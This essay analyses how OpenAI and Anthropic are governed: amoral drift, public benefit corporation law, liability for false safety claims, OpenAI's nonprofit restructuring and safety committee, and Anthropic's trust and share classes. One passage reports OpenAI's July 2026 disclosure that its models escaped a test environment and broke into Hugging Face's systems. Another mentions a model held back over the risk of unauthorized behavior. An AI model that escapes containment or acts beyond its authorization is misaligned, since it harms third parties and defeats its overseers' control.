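In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a related problem they called "amoral drift". A company's shares might be worth $100 if it avoids a harmful but profitable practice, and $110 if it adopts the practice. A buyer who intends to adopt it could then offer $105. Most shareholders might prefer the company to stay as it is, even at a cost of $5 a share. But each owns so little that refusing to sell won't affect the result, so each sells for the extra $5, and the company changes hands. A board with the legal right to reject the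 offer can prevent a sale that most shareholders didn't want.

A hostile buyer for a $1.5 trillion company is hard to imagine, and Anthropic's founders and trust could stop one anyway. MPower's situation is more relevant to a frontier AI developer. A company with $900.9 billion of computing commitments that ran short of cash might have to accept whatever rescue its creditors offered. PBC status would let its directors consider safety when choosing among offers, but it wouldn't produce a better one.

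Profit can also override safety commitments without a takeover. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to AI companies and doubted that their unusual structures would hold, because the companies depend so heavily on investors and scarce staff. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors who removed him sat on a nonprofit's board and owed investors even less than PBC directors do. Tallarita, writing soon afterwards, took the episode as a warning not to expect too much of corporate governance in AI. In a later interview with Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, he discussed what could make safety commitments last when they conflict with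 profit.

Another reply to the critics is that shareholders have interests beyond the price of one stock. Someone with 1 percent of their savings in Anthropic, perhaps through an index fund, would lose far more from an AI disaster that damaged the other 99 percent than they could gain from an early release. On this view, a cautious board is doing what most of its shareholders would want. The argument is reasonable for index investors but much weaker for employees or early backers whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic, and it covers only harms large enough to move the whole market.

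### What other companies' experience can tell us

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to the law firm Weil. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva Systems, which makes software for the drug industry. All of them are much smaller than Anthropic.

Veeva is the most encouraging example of shareholders accepting the PBC form. It listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after shareholders approved the change with nearly all the votes cast. But selling software to drug companies rarely forces a choice between profit and the public interest. It is hard to find a listed PBC whose board gave up a large profit for its stated public benefit over shareholders' objections, so there is little evidence about how such a dispute would end.

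Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, came closer to a test. It was never a PBC, but it held a social responsibility certificate from the nonprofit B Lab and would have had to become a PBC to keep it. In 2017, two years after Etsy went public, activist investors demanded better results. Etsy replaced its chief executive, cut staff and let the certificate lapse. It then did very well for its shareholders.

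xAI, which was registered in Nevada, dropped its benefit status without an announcement, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, more than a year later.

Delaware's original act set higher voting thresholds for switching to or from PBC status, and it let some shareholders who opposed a conversion make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. Neither rule is in today's statute. Unless its charter requires more, a PBC can now drop the status the way it makes most other charter changes, with a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company jointly owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Under the default rule, public investors therefore could not remove Anthropic's PBC status, or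 block its removal, without that company's support.

### When a safety claim is false

Shareholders who can't win a claim over how directors balanced competing interests may do better by showing that the company misled them. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement that mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the issue price of $83 a share, or about $81.3 billion for the 980 million shares in Anthropic's main offering. Actual losses would be far smaller. At the early December price of $91.88, someone who bought at the issue price and still holds the shares has lost nothing.

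A statement has to be specific before anyone can prove it false. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei told the audience that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" was in Anthropic's DNA, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Courts usually treat such remarks as puffery, general self-praise that no sensible investor relies on. But the founders' account of holding back a model describes events, so internal emails or test records could contradict it.

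For statements outside the offering documents, investors generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them and that this cost them money. Securities law can apply to safety claims. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had found a safety problem in its flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. The families of the 346 people who died in the crashes had to seek compensation by other routes.

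Consumer law protects customers in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A first case often ends in an order to stop, and heavy fines follow if the company violates that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. An AI company that sold subscriptions by advertising safety tests it had never run could face the same kind of action. A 2025 California law goes further by forbidding large frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

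All of these rules work better against false statements about the past than against broken promises. If a company sincerely meant to pause at some level of danger and changed its mind two years later, the original promise wasn't a lie. Someone would have to prove that the company never intended to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

A company can also lower its legal risk by warning investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may reflect a weaker commitment than the founders profess, but it may equally reflect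 lawyers' caution, since a precise promise in a prospectus is easier to sue over than a vague one.

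## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI's for-profit company has never depended on owning most of its shares. When OpenAI began seeking investors in 2019, it set out to raise money without giving them control of the company.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

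TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million. That investor keeps the first $1 billion that the stake earns. If the stake earns $3 billion, the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. But if it earns $900 million, or 90 times the investment, the nonprofit gets nothing. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which its founders thought might happen if they succeeded in building AGI.

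Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap when Fortune (2019) asked. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the 100-fold cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would take it past 600-fold within a decade. So even before OpenAI abolished the caps, outsiders couldn't tell how much the public stood to gain from them.

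The nonprofit's board had full control of the partnership, and investors had no vote. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the papers. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict, including decisions about payouts. On paper, the mission outranked profit in everything the company did, a much stronger commitment than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation.

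### Four days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. The board could do this without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out minutes before the public did.

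By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Their motives included money as well as loyalty. Sutskever also signed the letter. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

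The board could legally have held out, but it would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the same people did the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them. It is hard to see how that would have helped the mission, although *The New York Times* reported that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

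The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding differs from the common description of the episode as a fight between safety and profit. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

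OpenAI never released the full report, and the board that commissioned it owed its seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back. Toner later said in a podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, trust and safety are hard to separate, since part-time directors can hardly oversee safety when they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

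In 2023, the board could not sustain its decision to fire Sam Altman once the staff had somewhere else to go. It is unclear whether the same would happen if the board stopped a model that its members thought dangerous, since staff might be more sympathetic to a clear safety case than to a vague statement about candor. Investors concluded that the nonprofit's interests could differ from theirs. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's leaders came to see a more conventional structure as essential for attracting large investors.

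### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the for-profit company to run itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent a year reviewing the restructuring and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. OpenAI had to accept about 20 conditions before she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

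The table draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares OpenAI's old structure, its first restructuring plan and the outcome. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics led by lawyers from two advocacy groups.

| | 2019 structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
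| Nonprofit's power | Full control of the company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion of shares | 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through its other powers |

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but only with two-thirds of the votes. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, the holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements. New investors have since diluted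 the Foundation's stake, so the 90 percent figure is now slightly lower.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or selling itself. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. That leaves the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement does not provide a veto. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

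The most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. On most other matters, they have the same freedom as the directors of any PBC. In the hypothetical three-month delay that costs Anthropic $1.1 billion, Anthropic's directors may weigh the lost sales against the danger. If OpenAI's directors faced the same choice, they would have to ignore the shareholders' loss.

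This rule is strong but has two weaknesses. First, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a new model sooner. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. OpenAI says it has reworded its mission over the years but that the goal has stayed the same. Second, OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which decisions count as "safety and security". Lobbying against an AI safety law, for example, might not count as one.

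### What the charity gave up

The restructuring abolished the profit caps. Investors, employees and the Foundation now hold ordinary shares, which can rise in value together without limit. Critics say this moved a large amount of wealth from a charity to investors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

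Whether the nonprofit lost money from the change in terms depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The caps were mostly secret, so this comparison assumes they let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old terms, but would receive $260 billion with its 26 percent of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion now. The new terms are better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion, so people who think AGI will transform the economy should be the most concerned about the change.

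Part of OpenAI's answer to this is the warrant, which gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The warrant would therefore pay out in the kind of scenario where the caps would have paid out. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss it makes up.

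Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argued that the deal gives the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives and makes it one of the best-funded charities ever. The point about timing is fair, because a claim on profits above a cap may pay nothing for decades, whereas the Foundation can sell shares. Taylor also announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to "AI resilience", which roughly means preparing society for AI's risks. So far the Foundation has been slow to spend. In March 2026 it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year (Not For Private Gain, 2026), about half a percent of a stake then worth nearly $200 billion. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent a year, although the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

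The shares also give the Foundation a reason to want the company to grow quickly. If the Foundation halts a release and the share price falls by 5 percent, it loses about $10 billion that it could have spent on medical research. OpenAI regards this link as an advantage because the mission and commercial success "advance together". Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular rewards speed. This concern seems somewhat overstated, because a disaster would destroy the warrant's value too, and under the old caps, the nonprofit also received money only if the company made enormous profits.

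### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, asked a federal court to undo the change. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board, and end the company's for-profit status.

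OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk had known about the plans and sued because he couldn't control OpenAI and wanted to help xAI, his rival company. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. He also testified that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" through hard work.

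The jury did not decide between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day.

So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust. The jurors also didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped them do it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk dismissed the result as "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The appeal may be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and the judge thought substantial evidence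 supported the jury's answer.

An earlier ruling in the case probably matters more for the future. Musk had also tried to sue on behalf of the nonprofit, but the court held that he had no standing, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). If a co-founder who gave $38 million can't enforce the charity's rights, an ordinary member of the public is unlikely to be able to. That leaves enforcement to the two attorneys general, who are elected officials with many other duties and whose successors may care less about the agreement than they did.

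### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance".

The Foundation can fire the company's directors, but critics object that the two boards have mostly the same members. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 might count as an attempt, but he was reinstated within days. Directors who sit on both boards have different duties in each role. The agreement with California requires them to attend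 annual training on the difference, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide together.

Taylor chairs both boards. At the Musk trial, he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may be weaker evidence than the coalition suggests. The coalition also objected to two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, because each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

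One of the conditions required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer at the company. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

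Christiano has warned that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of human control and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The other Foundation directors, who also sit on the company's board, can outvote him and Kolter. The two have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined.

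### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month two leaders of its safety work resigned. Altman was an original member. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left in September 2024, when the committee gained the power to delay launches. The restructuring kept it as a committee of the nonprofit and required a contract giving it, in effect, the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions.

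The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power matters because a threshold covers only the dangers that someone anticipated. Kolter told AP, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns range from help with weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Normally, though, the committee doesn't decide what OpenAI releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough, gives that decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from an internal group of safety staff. The board can reverse the decision. Critics object that the person responsible for the company's growth decides first, leaving the committee to notice a problem and step in. The framework dates from April 2025, and as of early September 2026 OpenAI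 had not revised it to reflect the restructuring or the powers the attorneys general secured for the committee.

The committee needs time and staff to notice problems, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full time. The company must provide the resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs, some of which staff had seen weeks before.

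There is better evidence that the committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back. His sworn testimony deserves some weight, but he didn't say which models were delayed or for how long. The company would accept a week's delay to finish a test much more easily than one that let a rival get ahead.

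On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns and did not mention the committee. Managers may have reached the right decision themselves, or they may have expected the committee to block the release. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has intervened, and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

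## How a trust and the founders control Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills four of its seven board seats. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders controls the shareholder vote that fills the other three.

### The trust as Anthropic announced it

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law serves a stated aim instead of particular beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's public benefit. Anthropic created a new class of stock for the trust, Class T, which pays no dividends but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

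A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so normally nobody would have a reason to sue trustees who neglected their job. Anthropic therefore gave the power to enforce the trust agreement to itself and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but not to the public.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a search that it said took a year. They included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and elect new trustees by majority vote. Before electing someone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, according to Zinner. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so at least one founder hears about a new trustee beforehand, although she has no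 vote on the choice.

At first the trust could elect only one director. Anthropic promised that the number would rise as time passed and the company raised more money, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust reached that majority well ahead of the deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced it on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

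The trust's majority didn't last long. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust did not use its right to a majority for much of the time that Anthropic was preparing its listing.

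### Five classes of stock

The trust kept its stock in the listing, and the founders gained a much stronger position. The table is based on the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, with a single share | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote | No |
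| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The Class F and Class A percentages describe votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trust's power is separate and can't meaningfully be added to those percentages. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent.

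The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a possible eighth founder, Ben Mann, in a footnote. Mann has been at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company called him a co-founder as recently as October 2026, but he has no say over the Class F share. A spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

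Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders have unusually small stakes in the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.3 percent of the total. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake higher, at about 2 percent, but still reported it as one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as chief executive.

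Suppose the founders choose a cautious policy that lowers Anthropic's value by $100 billion. They own about 9 percent of the shares between them, so they lose about $9 billion and the other shareholders lose about $91 billion. An investor could reasonably object that other shareholders bear most of the loss from the founders' decision. For someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic, this is an advantage, because the people with the votes have less to lose from caution than a majority owner would. The founders still have a lot to lose, since each one's shares were worth about $20 billion at the issue price.

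### Electing a director

Suppose that in an ordinary election for one of the three general seats, the founders' company supports a candidate who favors slower releases, and every Class A share is voted for a rival who promises faster ones. The founders' candidate would win by 50.1 percent to 49.9 percent. In practice the margin would be larger, because the founders together also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than the 980 million sold in the main offering. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

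A majority of the seven founders decides how the Class F share votes. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four are therefore enough. If the Amodei siblings agree, they need two other founders to join them.

The public has a say only when the founders can't reach a majority, for example if three support each candidate and the seventh abstains. The founders' 50.1 percent, which comes from the Class F share, then splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote, such as 70 to 30, so the result is the same as if the Class F share didn't exist.

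The trustees use the Class T share to fill the trust's four seats without a shareholder vote, although Zinner reports that one of the four needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, the same number that the founders control, so its majority depends on someone else's agreement.

The founders can't get around the trust by enlarging the board, because Class T directors must make up a majority of the authorized seats, however many there are.

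Outside investors lost the right to elect their own director when Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic had given newer investors this right when it set up the trust in 2023, so that the board would hear their views directly. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital held the seat in October 2026. The general vote now fills all three seats that don't belong to the trust, so the founders now control the seat that investors used to fill.

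### Removing the chief executive

The board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the shareholders and the trustees cannot. With every seat filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three.

The case is harder if the trustees have lost confidence in him but only two of their four directors agree. The trustees can't tell the other two how to vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to remove the reluctant directors, find replacements and wait for the new board to vote. The founders couldn't use their general vote to stop this, but it could take weeks, and the seat that needs an additional approval might take longer.

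An empty board seat makes it harder to dismiss the chief executive. With the board as it was in early October, the three trust directors would have tied 3–3 if the other three directors had opposed them. The chief executive could break ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal, so the motion would have failed. If his conflict had also kept him from voting, the motion would have passed 3–2.

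Even after a successful vote to dismiss him, Amodei could stay on the board, because the founders' general vote controls his seat. The staff might also support him, as OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, but Anthropic's can vote on some matters, and their votes could help the founders overrule the trust that had brought about the dismissal.

### Overriding the trust

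Public shareholders can't abolish the trust by themselves, because the founders can defeat any general resolution. Amazon and Google couldn't ordinarily vote on such a resolution. But Mowshowitz concludes from his reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them.

This makes Class E stock more important than its narrow voting rights suggest. Employees who hold it get no share of profits and don't vote in ordinary director elections, but according to Popular AI, they do vote on "specified protections" in the company's structure. Holders lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. Employees therefore have no formal say in whether Anthropic releases a model, but they can affect whether the trust keeps its power over the people who make that decision.

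Anthropic called the trust an experiment and designed it with a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to increase as the trust gained power. For years nobody outside the company could check how large it was, and critics worried that a few rich investors might be able to reach it.

The charter covered only part of this. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes thresholds from an earlier version of the charter, including one of 85 percent of the general voting power. That total excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. However, loops found that the charter of September 2026 let shareholders convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock only if the trust consented. loops reasoned that any way to remove the trust without its consent had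 to be in the trust agreement.

According to Fortune, the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, saw the investors' power to terminate the trust as an advantage of Anthropic's design over OpenAI's. Investors have good reason to want such a power if they fear that the people protecting a company's mission will wreck the company. The power protects investors much less if founders and employees hold it, since the founders may share the trustees' willingness to give up profit.

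It could also weaken the trust in the kind of dispute it exists for. If the trustees thought the founders were being reckless, they could appoint directors to restrain them, and the founders could ask employees to help remove that restraint. Many employees hold Anthropic shares and would lose money from a long delay. But many also joined because of the company's mission, and they know more about its models than any outside investor does, so they might refuse. The founders' need to persuade them is a real protection, but it depends on what employees believe at the time and how much they have been told.

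### After the founders

The founders could keep their special vote even after donating most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so retirement will eventually end it. The founders can name ranked successors, Dina reports, but the names are confidential. A shareholder buying stock today therefore can't find out who is next in line for a part in the controlling vote.

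Once the special share is gone, Class A holders will control the general vote and the three seats that the founders now fill. They won't be able to replace all three directors at once because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. This arrangement slows down hostile buyers, but most large American companies have dropped it because it also makes directors less responsive to shareholders. An investor might win the three seats over several elections and still face the trust's four directors.

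Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class T share has no expiry date. Anthropic has also planned for the share ending up with someone who isn't committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. The company told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

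### Are the trustees independent and qualified?

The trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they don't profit from a fast release. This is a better safeguard than OpenAI has, since its nonprofit owns part of the company. But the trustees could lose their independence in other ways, and critics have focused on how people join and leave the trust.

The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The concern about independence is weaker now that only Shah remains of the original five, but it still applies because each group of trustees chooses the next, and people tend to choose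 colleagues who think as they do.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's more recent departure looks worse. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A rule against owning shares doesn't address that incentive, but a ban on working for the company for a few years after leaving the trust would.

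Cuéllar's departure left two of the trust's five seats open. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one in October, and the other was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Four trustees can do the work of five, so this vacancy mattered less than the empty board seat, which left the trust without its majority among the directors in office.

The trustees have impressive backgrounds, but AI safety isn't prominent in them. Shah works in global health. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

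Anthropic's prospectus lists the fields in which the company intends trustees to have expertise, starting with AI safety, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano had expertise in AI safety, but he left the trust in 2024 for a government job, and none of the four current trustees built a career in the field.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) replied in general terms that the trust chooses people for expertise in many areas. Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies, and she praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the accepted view in his field. These qualities suit trustees, whose main job is choosing directors, because they can recognize a director who asks good questions about safety tests without being able to run the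 tests themselves.

The directors on the board's safety and risk committee are not AI safety researchers either. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry what it is like to hold back a valuable product until trials are finished. But when a model's test results are ambiguous, both the committee and the trustees would need someone to explain them, and the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic. At OpenAI, a computer scientist chairs the equivalent committee.

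### The missing trust agreement

For three years, Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not verify much of this structure, including the failsafe and whether a private contract restricted the trust's choice of directors. On 7 October, loops urged Anthropic to publish the documents, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

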